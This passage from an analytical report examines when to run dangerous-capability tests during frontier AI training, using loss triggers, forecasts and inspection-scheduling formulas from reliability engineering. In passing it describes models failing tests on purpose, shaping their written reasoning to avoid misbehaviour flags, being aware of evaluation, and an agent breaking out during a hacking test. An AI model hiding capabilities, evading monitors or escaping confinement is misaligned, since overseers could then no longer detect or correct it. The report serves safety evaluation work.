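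The floor affects how large a drop in loss should trigger a test. If the floor is 0.6, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 44% of the avoidable error, but if it is 0.3, the same fall removes only 15%. Pachocki expects smaller gains in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, so a developer that keeps testing at every 0.02 drop in loss would let more and more capability build up between tests.

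Comparing developers is harder still, because they cut text into tokens differently. Microsoft got round this by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's own evaluation text with the same tokenizer, the program that does the cutting. It scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, whom thezvi quotes. Suleyman suggests that companies may need to report bits per byte instead:

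bits per byte = loss ÷ 0.693 ÷ average bytes per token

With four bytes per token, a loss of 0.819 is 0.30 bits per byte. A model with three bytes per token and a loss of 0.65 would look better per token, but it is slightly worse per byte, at 0.31 bits.

The figures may not be fully comparable even within OpenAI. thezvi mentions a concern that the published curve doesn't correct for the tokenizer change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He also reports that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out text is small. Within a single run, the tokenizer and test text stay the same, so these objections are much weaker when loss is used to trigger a full test than when it is used as an industry limit.

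### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, along with Kaplan's objections to using loss as the basis for a limit. He calls loss an excellent research tool, good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thinks a limit based on it would have serious drawbacks, mainly that reinforcement learning raises ability without changing the loss. The table adds three Claude models to the OpenAI scores given earlier. All the scores use Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and come from IT之家's report on Kaplan's article.

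| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Almost the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Almost the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Almost the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the same scores and adds Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data. A cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

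So a fall in loss is a good reason to run a full test, but a flat loss is no reason to skip one. If OpenAI had tested only when loss fell 0.02 below GPT-4's 0.91, GPT-4.5 would have triggered a test, but GPT-4o, o1 and o3 would not. thezvi reads OpenAI's curve as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. He also notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses. But GPT-4.5 came out before any model could complete UK AISI's expert hacking exercises, while GPT-5.5 finished AISI's 32-step network attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

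Loss may become more informative again. OpenAI's loss curve fell steeply in 2026. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term investment in research and computing, and less to AI doing the research. thezvi doubts that the lower loss caused the models' leap in mathematics, since everything else about them was improving too.

According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan also thinks a limit on loss would be easy to cheat, because developers could make the number worse with almost no downside, for example by adjusting how they train, without weakening the model. One obvious way is to keep the learning rate high, which makes the loss look worse, and average checkpoints to get back most of the missing ability.

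His remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make models misbehave. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Consistent with his argument, IT之家 reports that misalignment scores in Anthropic's automated tests fell as the pretrained model got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that larger models are also more aware of being tested, which complicates the comparison.

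The last two objections are much stronger against a shared limit than against a private trigger. A developer that uses loss only to schedule its own tests gains little by falsifying it, and reaching the trigger leads to an extra test, not a ban. The objection about reinforcement learning applies to both the limit and the trigger.

Instead of a single cap, Kaplan proposes tracking models' ability after post-training (for instance with the Epoch index), their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Faisal says embedded outside auditors would verify the figures. Of the three measures, only the index takes little enough effort to run on every checkpoint. Testing whether a model can evade monitoring is itself a full dangerous-capability evaluation, and METR relied on non-public information from Anthropic to assess how much AI speeds up research there.

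### How well loss works inside one run

Loss is a better guide to one pretraining run than to a company's whole line of models. When researchers kept the text, tokenizer and architecture fixed, models of different sizes with the same loss got the same scores on a range of tasks. Some skills stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell below a particular value, even when scoring was continuous. But in a pooled analysis of published experiments, task scores scaled predictably with compute in only 39% of cases, and small changes to the set-up could completely alter the relation.

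Testing based on loss also adjusts to the end of the run, unlike compute-based rules. Using the earlier figures from Tissue and colleagues' formula, testing after every 0.02 drop in loss would mean one or two full tests between days 40 and 60 of the example run, one between days 60 and 80, and four in the last 20 days, when the learning rate decays. The formula was fitted to a small model, so the right step for a frontier run would be different.

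It gives no warning of a single narrow skill, though, because one skill barely moves an average over all text.

### Benchmarks and easier versions of the task

General benchmarks capture the gains from reinforcement learning, which is why the index separates o3 from GPT-4o, but they become less useful as models improve. Pachocki points out that models had largely saturated the benchmarks of the GPT-3 era by GPT-4, and that most modern ones would make little sense for GPT-2. A developer therefore has to replace its trigger benchmarks every few model generations and work out again what score should prompt a full test. There is also no fixed interval between a rise in a general score and the appearance of any particular dangerous capability.

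A model succeeds at easier versions of the dangerous task before it succeeds at the full task, and staff can estimate how much earlier. Suppose an attack has 32 independent, equally hard steps, the log-odds of success on each step rise by one with each doubling, and the full attack reaches 5% success on day 80 of the example run. Staff can also start the model partway through the attack, with the earlier steps already done.

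| Steps left to the model | Success when the full attack succeeds 1% of the time | Day on which it reaches 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1% | 80 |
| 16 | 10% | 48 |
| 8 | 32% | 28 |

The half-length version gives about a month's warning. With 40 tasks, ten attempts per task and a million tokens per attempt, it would cost $4,000 per checkpoint.

There is some evidence that models partly succeed at a task before any model completes it. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing an average of half the steps in UK AISI's 32-step network attack two months before Mythos Preview first finished it. Counting the steps completed in failed attempts requires no extra testing.

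The estimate from the shortened attack fails if one step is much harder than the rest. If that step is in the second half, the success rate on the shortened attack also stays near zero and gives no warning. If it is in the first half, the shortened attack skips it and prompts a full test too early, which is the less serious mistake. Staff can reduce the problem by starting some attempts just before whichever step stopped the previous checkpoint.

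### Writing down a forecast first

A developer can also use smaller models to predict a checkpoint's score, and investigate if the actual score differs. In one trial, researchers trained a ladder of small models using 1% of the compute of two larger ones, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They predicted the loss on each task from model size and data, then the score from that loss. The predictions for both larger models were within two points on four multiple-choice tasks, but the average error on four others was 6.9 points. For the example run, 1% of the compute would cost $2 million.

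*Certified Safe* (2024) would build such forecasts into regulation. It proposes a US licensing scheme for AI models based on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A developer planning to train with more than 1e26 FLOP would need permission before it started, and the permission would specify estimates of how the model's capabilities would progress. The paper also suggests that any regulatory scheme consider using "checkpoint capability estimation" to determine how unpredictable and manageable training is. In this method, the developer records the scores it expects at certain checkpoints, and a mismatch with the actual scores triggers a closer look.

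In the invented example below, the developer forecasts a gain of one unit of log-odds per doubling on a set of easier hacking tasks, but the true gain is 1.5. Each checkpoint attempts 140 tasks, and the limit is the highest score that sampling error would normally produce if the forecast were right.

| Day | Forecast | Limit | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5% | 9% | 5% |
| 50 | 13% | 18% | 19% |
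| 75 | 20% | 27% | 36% |

The day-50 score is just over the limit and the day-75 score is far above it. Neither score is necessarily dangerous, but the developer now knows that its model of the run is wrong, so it should no longer rely on its estimate of when training will reach the real threshold. A score far below the forecast is also worth investigating, since it could mean a fault in training, weak elicitation or a model that is failing on purpose.

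The method depends on accurate forecasts. If predictions are typically wrong by about seven points, as they were on the harder tasks in the trial, the limits for days 50 and 75 rise to about 30% and 39%, and neither score triggers a full test. Scores on the dangerous task itself are even harder to forecast, because small models score zero on it, which leaves no trend to extrapolate.

A developer could also forecast high scores to avoid being surprised. *Certified Safe* would require it to defend those forecasts before training began, which is a reasonable check, but the proposal warns that companies might report fraudulent test data. Its threshold would also narrowly exclude the example run, though the regulator could include models slightly below it.

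### Measurements inside the model

Signals inside a model can change before its test scores do, as they did in BERT and in grokking. But those early signals came from small models learning simple skills, and researchers knew which mechanism to look for. Nobody has identified the parts of a model that would let it break into a network. Such measurements can also easily mislead, as the false alarms from Howe's signal for induction heads show.

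The local learning coefficient doesn't require staff to know what they are looking for. It measures how much of a model's flexibility the model is using. Imagine changing the parameters around a checkpoint at random, and counting the share of changes that raise the loss by less than a small amount ε. As ε shrinks, so does the share, roughly in proportion to

ε^λ

where λ is the coefficient. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², both parameters matter, halving ε halves the share, and λ is 1. If the loss is only w₁², the second parameter can take any value, the share falls by a factor of √2, and λ is ½. A large network has many redundant parameters, so its λ is far below half their number. A rise suggests that the model has begun to use a more complicated method.

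Researchers estimate the coefficient by making many small noisy updates around a checkpoint and averaging how much the loss rises. If that took a billion tokens, it would cost about $12,000 per checkpoint at the example run's training price. In small transformers, the coefficient shifts at the boundaries between stages of learning, including some that hardly show in the loss curve. This is better evidence that the coefficient can show when a change happened than that it can predict one. Developers also can't tell from the coefficient what the model has learned, so at frontier scale they might get an alarm for every new skill, including harmless ones. The coefficient is worth recording for stored checkpoints, but it is currently a weak basis for a testing schedule.

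### When a trigger fails

Triggers work worst when nobody foresaw the skill. Easier versions of a task exist only if someone has thought of the task, and a forecast covers only the scores someone has recorded. Loss and the local learning coefficient can still show that the model has changed, but the full test that follows an alarm may not contain the right tasks. Pachocki's account of the mathematics results is a warning, because the speed of the change surprised people who had worked in the field even though OpenAI was already testing its models on open problems.

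A signal can also lag behind the capability it tracks. Cheap tests are especially prone to this because they limit tokens to save money. On UK AISI's short hacking tasks, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened one model's 80% time horizon sixfold. That is 2.6 doublings, or about 11 months of progress at the 4.2-month doubling time that AISI estimates for METR's horizons. A developer using the low cap would have to set its alarm threshold far below the dangerous level, and regularly compare capped and uncapped scores to work out how far below.

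A warning signal can also become unreliable when people train to it. IT之家 reports that Kaplan invoked Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. If benchmark questions leak into the training data, scores rise without any gain in skill and the developer runs a needless full test. Pressure to keep scores low is more dangerous, because staff who know that an alarm could halt their run may choose weaker prompts for the daily check or drop a task that keeps setting it off.

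A model can learn to avoid an alarm if developers train it against whatever sets the alarm off. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI uses flags for misbehaviour to decide whether to continue or modify training, and such flags may rely partly on models' written reasoning. According to IT之家, Kaplan concedes that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what its written reasoning contains when told to. A fall in flags is therefore harder to interpret in a stronger model.

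Developers can limit the damage by keeping the daily tasks out of the training data, changing them often and having a separate team run them. They also need to run some full tests on fixed dates, even if no alarm has gone off, because a lack of alarms could mean either that the model is harmless or that the checks can't detect the danger.

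## How would reliability engineers schedule the tests?

Even a developer with good triggers needs some full tests on fixed dates. Since the early 1960s, engineers have studied how far apart such tests should be. A standby generator can break while it sits idle, and nobody finds out until someone tests it or the power fails. A model that has crossed a capability threshold during training is a similar hidden failure. The engineers' basic rule weighs the cost of a test against the harm from leaving a failure undetected. For the example run, it gives anything from two tests a day to a single test at the end, depending mainly on how much harm an undetected dangerous model would do per day, which nobody knows.

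### The square-root rule

Barlow, Hunter and Proschan published the standard solution in 1963, and Barlow and Proschan included it in a textbook two years later. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter from a later textbook by Nakagawa, gives hospital generators and stored missiles as examples. Applied to a training run, the rule needs three numbers:

- c, the cost of one test
- r, the chance per day that the model crosses a threshold
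- d, the cost of each day that the model spends above the threshold without the developer knowing

Testing every T days costs c ÷ T per day. A crossing goes unnoticed for T ÷ 2 days on average, so

cost per day = c/T + r × d × T/2

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2c ÷ (r × d))

Young's rule for saving checkpoints has the same form, and so does a classic formula for how much stock a shop should order at a time. An evaluation lag of L days adds r × d × L to the daily cost, but it doesn't change the best interval because that term doesn't contain T.

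Suppose a test costs 100,000 dollars, the developer expects one crossing in the 100-day run (r = 1%), and d is 1 million dollars. The best interval is then √20, or about 4.5 days, so the developer runs 22 tests for 2.2 million dollars. Testing and the wait between tests together cost about 45,000 dollars a day. A five-day lag adds another 50,000 dollars a day, so shortening the lag by one day saves 1 million dollars over the run, the price of ten tests.

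The table shows the best interval in days for r = 1%. A test might cost 1 million dollars if the attempts are long, and 5 million if staff first anneal a side branch.

| Cost of one test | d = $100,000 | d = $1 million | d = $10 million | d = $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 14 | 4.5 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| $1 million | 45 | 14 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| $5 million | 100 | 32 | 10 | 3.2 |

The square-root formula is an approximation that works best for short intervals. The exact equation in *Inspection Policies* gives 4.4 days instead of 4.5, and 86 days instead of 100. If the chance of a crossing during the whole run is only one in ten, every interval becomes about three times as long, and some are longer than the run.

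The cost of a test, c, should include any delay it causes to the training run. If the developer halts training for seven days for each test, c rises to about 14 million dollars, and the best interval at d = 1 million rises from 4.5 days to 53. If training continues during tests but one in 20 harmless checkpoints triggers a false alarm that halts the run for a week, each test costs an extra 700,000 dollars on average, and the best interval rises to about 13 days.

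### What does a day of not knowing cost?

One way to estimate d is to multiply the daily chance of a disaster by the damage it would do. A chance of 1 in 10,000 and damage of $10 billion give $1 million a day, while a chance of 1 in 1,000 and damage of $100 billion give $100 million a day. Neither pair of guesses is unreasonable, but the first leads to a test every four and a half days and the second to a test every 11 hours.

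Only harm that the developer would prevent if it knew should count toward d. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) argue that when a company monitors AI agents in use, an evaluation is useless if the company can't change anything in response, however often it repeats the evaluation. Similarly, d is zero for a developer that would carry on training and using its model after a bad result.

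The rule still works fairly well when the guess at d is moderately wrong. If the interval is k times the best one, the developer's costs are (k + 1/k) ÷ 2 times the minimum. A guess at d that is wrong by a factor of four makes the interval twice or half as long as the best one, which raises costs by only 25%. A guess that is wrong by a factor of 100 makes the interval ten times too long or too short, and costs are about five times the minimum.

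The formula also works backwards, to show what a schedule implies about d:

d = 2c ÷ (r × T²)

With 100,000-dollar tests and r = 1%, a developer that tests every 10 days acts as if a day of not knowing costs 200,000 dollars, a tenth of its daily hardware bill. A developer that leaves the last 50 days untested, as the old 2x rule allowed, acts as if that day costs 8,000 dollars. This lower figure is hard to defend for a model that might be able to break into company networks. If r is only 0.1%, both figures are ten times higher, but 80,000 dollars a day still seems low.

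### Capping the risk instead

Engineers often set a limit on the risk of failure instead of putting a price on a disaster. *Inspection Policies* describes testing a standby generator at the longest interval that keeps the chance of a broken generator during a power cut below a fixed limit. A report for the US Federal Railroad Administration similarly calculates how often to inspect equipment so that, with a stated level of confidence, no more than a certain percentage of the units in service have failed.

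For a training run, the chance that the model is above a threshold without the developer knowing is, at any given moment, roughly

r × (T/2 + L)

With r = 1%, an interval of 10 days and a lag of five, the probability is 10%. Testing more often can't bring it below 5%, because the lag alone contributes that much. To reach 1%, the developer would have to test every day and get results in half a day. A cap on this probability suits a regulator better than the square-root rule, because it is easier to debate publicly what probability is acceptable than how much a catastrophe would cost, but applying the cap still requires an estimate of r.

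### Tests that miss

Suppose a test detects a crossing with probability p, and each miss is independent of the last. The developer waits half an interval for the next test, and then one more interval for each miss. The expected number of misses is (1 − p) ÷ p, so

average delay = T/2 + T × (1 − p)/p = T × (1/p − 1/2)

Putting this into the cost formula multiplies the best interval by √(p ÷ (2 − p)). The 4.5-day interval shrinks to 4.0 days when p = 0.9, 2.6 days when p = 0.5, and 1.5 days when p = 0.2.

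By the same calculation, with each test run at its best interval, a test that catches 90% of crossings is worth choosing over one that catches 50% if it costs less than about 2.5 times as much. The limit falls to about 1.4 times when the other test catches 75%.

The weak point is the assumption that tests miss independently of one another. If a test misses because its tasks are wrong or the elicitation is poor, the next test will probably miss for the same reason, so testing more often won't help. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* solves the scheduling problem exactly for tests that can miss and take time, whatever the pattern of failures. An older letter, *A Criterion for the Economic Application of Imperfect Inspections*, gives a rule for deciding whether inspecting is worth the money. It may not be if the tests rarely catch anything or a missed failure costs little.

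### When the risk changes during the run

Few machines fail at a constant rate. Keller dealt with this in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* (1974) by treating checks as so frequent that they have a density, n checks per day, which can vary over time. At any moment the daily cost is c × n + r × d ÷ 2n, and it is lowest when

n = √(r × d ÷ 2c)

The gap to the next test is then about 1/n, which is the square-root rule applied separately at each moment. This shortcut is fairly accurate. In an example in *Inspection Policies* with a part that wears out, Keller's method puts the first check about 14% earlier than the best schedule does, and by the 14th check the difference is less than 1%.

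Suppose the risk in the example run is low until the model overtakes its predecessor on day 20, and four times higher after day 80 than just before it, because the learning rate falls and the data improves at the same time. The numbers below still assume one expected crossing in total, with c at $100,000 and d at $1 million.

| Days | Chance of a crossing per day | Best interval | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
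| 0–20 | 0.1% | 14 days | 1 |
| 20–80 | 0.7% | 5.3 days | 11 |
| 80–100 | 2.8% | 2.7 days | 7 or 8 |

This schedule costs only about 10% less than testing every 4.5 days throughout, even though the risk varies 28-fold. The square root reduces the effect of these differences, so evenly spaced tests are nearly as good if the developer has chosen the right number of them. Seven or eight tests in the last 20 days would also need more reviewers than most testing teams have.

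Keller's formula also gives a reason to doubt the old compute ratios. If each doubling of compute carries the same chance of a crossing, r falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the day of the run, and the best interval grows with the square root of t. The interval on day 80 should then be twice as long as on day 20, but a 2x, 4x or 6x rule makes it four times as long. If d also grows as the model becomes more useful to a thief, the best interval grows more slowly, and if d rises in proportion to t, it stays constant.

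*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) finds a similar pattern in the different problem of working out which stage of a long process caused a bad final result. Evenly spaced inspections are best for the worst case when all stages obscure the evidence equally, but when some obscure it more, inspections should be concentrated there. A developer faces a problem close to this one when deciding which archived copies to keep so that it can later find out when a skill appeared.

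### When nobody can estimate the rate

Engineers who have no estimate of r can minimise the worst case. For a fixed number of tests, even spacing does this best, since any other arrangement leaves a longer gap somewhere.

If the number of tests isn't fixed, the worst moment for a crossing is just after a test. The developer then pays for all the tests so far, the next test, and d for every day of the gap. By a later crossing, the developer has paid for more tests, so each gap has to be c ÷ d days shorter than the one before to keep the worst total the same throughout the run. At the same prices as before, that is 0.1 days. The first gap is 4.4 days, the run has 45 tests, and the worst possible total is about 4.5 million dollars. Testing every 4.5 days could cost up to 6.7 million.

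Following this schedule exactly would be impractical because the last few tests would be only hours apart. The gaps also shrink because the calculation counts money the developer has already spent, which shouldn't affect when it tests next. The useful result is that a developer with no idea of the risk should test about twice as often as one confident of a 1% daily rate.

Engineers can use partial knowledge of when equipment fails to schedule inspections. Kander and Raviv (1974), in *Maintenance when Failure Distribution of Equipment is Only Partially Known*, assume only that the failure rate rises with age and that engineers know one point on the curve, such as the age by which a tenth of units have failed. They then find the schedule with the lowest maximum expected cost. *Inspection schedules* (2001) extends Keller's approach to cases where the failure pattern is entirely unknown, and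 covers inspections that take time and sometimes miss failures. A developer might be able to supply the one point Kander and Raviv need, for example by judging that a model has a one in ten chance of crossing a threshold by day 40. All of these methods still require d.

### Looking for the warning sign

Maintenance engineers have another approach, which uses neither r nor d. *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), a report from United Airlines for the US Department of Defense, gave the field its name. Many parts give a sign before they fail, such as a bearing that begins to vibrate. The P–F interval is the time from the first detectable sign (P, for potential failure) to the failure itself (F). ABS, the American Bureau of Shipping, advises engineers to look for such a sign first. Testing for hidden failures, which the square-root rule covers, is for cases with no such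 sign where regular overhaul or replacement doesn't work either.

Inspections must be closer together than the P–F interval, or a part could go from healthy to broken between two of them. According to Reliabilityweb's *RCM on condition task interval determination*, inspecting every half P–F interval is usually enough, and the US Navy schedules more inspections within that interval for failures that threaten safety.

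On a training run, the sign is a score at a warning threshold below the dangerous one. The warning interval W then has to cover the gap between tests, the evaluation lag L and the time S that staff need to put safeguards in place:

T ≤ (W − L − S) ÷ n

One way to choose n is to set the largest acceptable chance ε that all n tests miss the sign. If each test independently catches the sign with probability p, then (1 − p)ⁿ must be no more than ε. With ε = 5%, the developer needs two tests if p = 0.8 and five if p = 0.5.

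Suppose the warning threshold is a 5% success rate and the skill becomes dangerous at 20%. The model reaches the warning threshold on day 50. The lag is five days, and staff need another five to respond. The result depends on b, which is how much the log-odds of success rise with each doubling of compute.

| b | Day on which the model reaches 20% | Warning interval | Longest gap, one test | Longest gap, two tests |
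|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | After the run ends | – | – | – |
| 2 | 86 | 36 days | 26 days | 13 days |
| 3 | 72 | 22 days | 12 days | 6 days |
| 5 | 62 | 12 days | 2 days | 1 day |
| 9 | 56 | 6 days | None | None |

At b = 9, the steepest value that UK AISI's two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview might imply, no testing frequency is enough. The model becomes dangerous about a day after the first result could arrive, while staff are still preparing. The developer would have to lower the warning threshold, shorten the lag or prepare the safeguards in advance.

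For equipment, the rule works only if the P–F interval is reasonably consistent, as Reliabilityweb points out. *Condition-Based Maintenance using Sensor Arrays and Telematics* (2013) says the interval is hard to calculate even for physical assets. It also says engineers sometimes measure the interval in stop-start cycles or units of output instead of hours, much as Anthropic measured its buffer in effective compute.

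Frontier developers already use a version of this rule. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that evaluations can't run constantly and says the usual practice is to set a safety buffer, in effective compute or in months, and a score that indicates the model is still that far from the threshold. Stelling and colleagues quote a framework in which the company says it may run its early warning tests more often, or move its alert threshold, if progress outpaces the buffer. They object that the company doesn't say how large the buffer is or what determines how often it tests, and without that information nobody can tell whether the buffer is longer than the gap between tests.

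Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that the whole approach rests on poorly supported assumptions. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. They describe two ways the buffer could fail. The gap between the warning skill and the dangerous one may be smaller than expected, so that the model acquires both between two tests. Or the two skills may share a cause and appear together, leaving no warning period. More frequent tests help in the first case but not in the second.

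Better tools can also use up the buffer without any training. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of security flaws. With new software around it, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt. That is a gain of 3.8 units of log-odds, equal to almost two doublings of compute at b = 2. A developer that tests with weak elicitation may therefore detect the start of the warning interval only after the interval has ended.

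Their objection seems strongest for skills that need one missing piece of knowledge, and weaker for long attacks, because testers can try shorter versions of those to get an earlier sign.

### A model of dangerous-capability testing

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of such testing that uses ideas from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last. The model rates danger on a single scale from 0 to 10 and assumes that AI systems rise one level per time step. There are tests at every level, with a sensitivity k that measures how well they detect danger there. A test above the system's true level always fails. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which a test succeeds, so it can be too low but never too high.

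If sensitivity is constant, the chance that evaluators have noticed a crossing is

1 − e^(−k × distance past the threshold)

and the estimate settles at about 1/k levels below the truth.

Bova and colleagues compare sensitive tests with tests a quarter as sensitive, and set the danger threshold at level 5. Setting k to 2 and 0.5 reproduces their results. The lags below are in time steps and cover only threshold crossings that evaluators eventually detect.

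| Where the tests are | Sensitive: lag | Sensitive: missed | Weak: lag | Weak: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even coverage of every level | 0.5 | Almost none | 1.5 | Just under 10% |
| Very few tests above level 6 | Just under 0.5 | About 10% | 1.27 | 40% |
| Threshold moved up to where tests are scarce | About 1 | Over 80% | About 1 | Over 80% |

If the example run climbed the whole scale in its 100 days, each step would take 10 days, so lags of 0.5 and 1.5 steps would be 5 and 15 days. When the tests are weak, removing most of the hard ones appears to shorten the lag from 1.5 to 1.27 steps, because crossings that would have been detected late are now never detected. A developer that reports only how quickly it noticed the crossings it found could therefore look better as its tests get worse.

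Uneven testing also biases the estimate. When Bova and colleagues put most of the tests above level 6 and few below, the estimate was far too low by the time the system reached the threshold, and the lag grew by about one step. Testing only the current frontier has the opposite problem, because evaluators who extrapolate from estimates that are too low also put their next tests too low. The paper recommends dividing a fixed budget between tests at the current frontier and tests above it. In another simulation, competition makes companies spend less and less on new tests. The estimate stays good while early investments last, then falls far behind the true level just past the threshold.

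Bova and colleagues present all these numbers as illustrations. Their model assumes that tests never give false alarms and that danger has only one dimension, and it leaves out AI models that fail tests on purpose. They looked at published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research and concluded that it would be hard to work out the real sensitivities from them. Their model includes neither a cost per test nor an interval between tests, so it can't be used to choose a schedule. It is more useful for deciding what the tests should contain. In the delay formula above, a suite with no tasks at the dangerous level has p = 0, so running it every day would not help.

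### Later uses for AI systems

Zhang and Esposito apply the square-root rule to an AI agent already in use. They penalize the error that builds up as the agent drifts from its last evaluation, and the best interval is again a square root, √(2c ÷ (κ × q)), where q is the speed of the drift and κ is the penalty for being wrong.

Zhang and Esposito's agent conducts job interviews, and human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of them between March and August 2026. From the scores, they estimated q and found that an evaluation stops being informative after about five weeks, when the agent's likely drift is as large as the biggest change they had seen after a software update. The estimate is imprecise because nearly all the movement came in a few jumps. Without the three software updates and one unexplained jump in late May, the data fitted an agent that didn't drift at all. The same problem could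 affect the rule in training, where skills may also arrive in jumps. Zhang and Esposito could estimate q only because they had six months of scores for an agent in normal use, and a developer has no such record for a dangerous skill that its models have never had.

*Cadence* (2026) schedules checks on coding agents while they work. After a check that finds only minor problems, it waits a few steps longer before the next one, up to a maximum. After a serious problem, it returns to the shortest interval. The reset would make sense in a training run too, but the longer waits would not, because a model keeps getting stronger after a checkpoint passes a test, while a coding agent that has behaved well may well continue to do so.

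*When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study of how often people should confirm an AI agent's steps, also borrows from inspection models. It considers the user's effort rather than the labour and repair bills that matter in engineering. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) adapt a wider set of methods, from definitions of failure to field monitoring. They find the old principles still usable but say new measurements are urgently needed because AI systems are changing so fast.

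### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a broken generator, which fails every test, a model could underperform on purpose and appear harmless in every test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model would hide a dangerous skill from all tests until the end of the run. If it gains the skill at a random moment, 50 days of the run remain on average, so the possibility of hiding adds five days to the expected delay, as much as the evaluation lag. Changing the test interval would not reduce this delay, but spending money on better elicitation or on studying the model's internal workings might.

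**Later undetected days may cost more than earlier ones.** This happens if the model keeps getting stronger, whereas the basic rule assumes that every day costs the same. If the harm after u days is 100,000 × u² dollars, which matches the earlier example at 10 days, the best interval is 5.3 days without a lag and 3.7 days with a five-day lag. Unlike in the basic rule, a longer lag is therefore a reason to test more often.

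With theft, by contrast, most of the damage happens when the thief copies the weights, and each later day adds little. If an agent could escape within hours of acquiring the skill to do so, finding out afterwards would prevent almost nothing, and only the warning-sign approach would help.

**The harm from a single missed problem may be irreversible.** The formula minimises average cost, which suits a hospital group with 200 generators because it can replace broken ones and its costs will be close to the average. A frontier developer trains a few large models a year, and one disaster could outweigh everything it saved on tests. That favours capping the probability of a disaster, or scheduling tests for the worst case, over minimising average cost.

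**There is no record of past failures from which to estimate r.** Ten comparable runs without a crossing would rule out only rates above 26% per run. A 26% rate spread over 100 days, with the same prices as before, gives a test about every nine days. But earlier runs aren't really comparable, because each new model is meant to be stronger than the last. ABS says engineers usually don't know the exact failure pattern of their equipment and don't need to, since they can tell whether a part wears out or breaks at random. Nobody can yet make that distinction for how a model learns to attack a network.

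**Testing can cause harm.** *Inspection Policies* mentions models in which checking a machine hastens its failure. Similarly, an AI agent can break out during a hacking test, as happened with Hugging Face. If each test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an incident that costs 1 billion dollars, the expected cost of a test rises by 100,000 dollars. This doubles the cost of the basic hacking test and lengthens the best interval between tests by about 40%. Better confinement would shorten the interval again.
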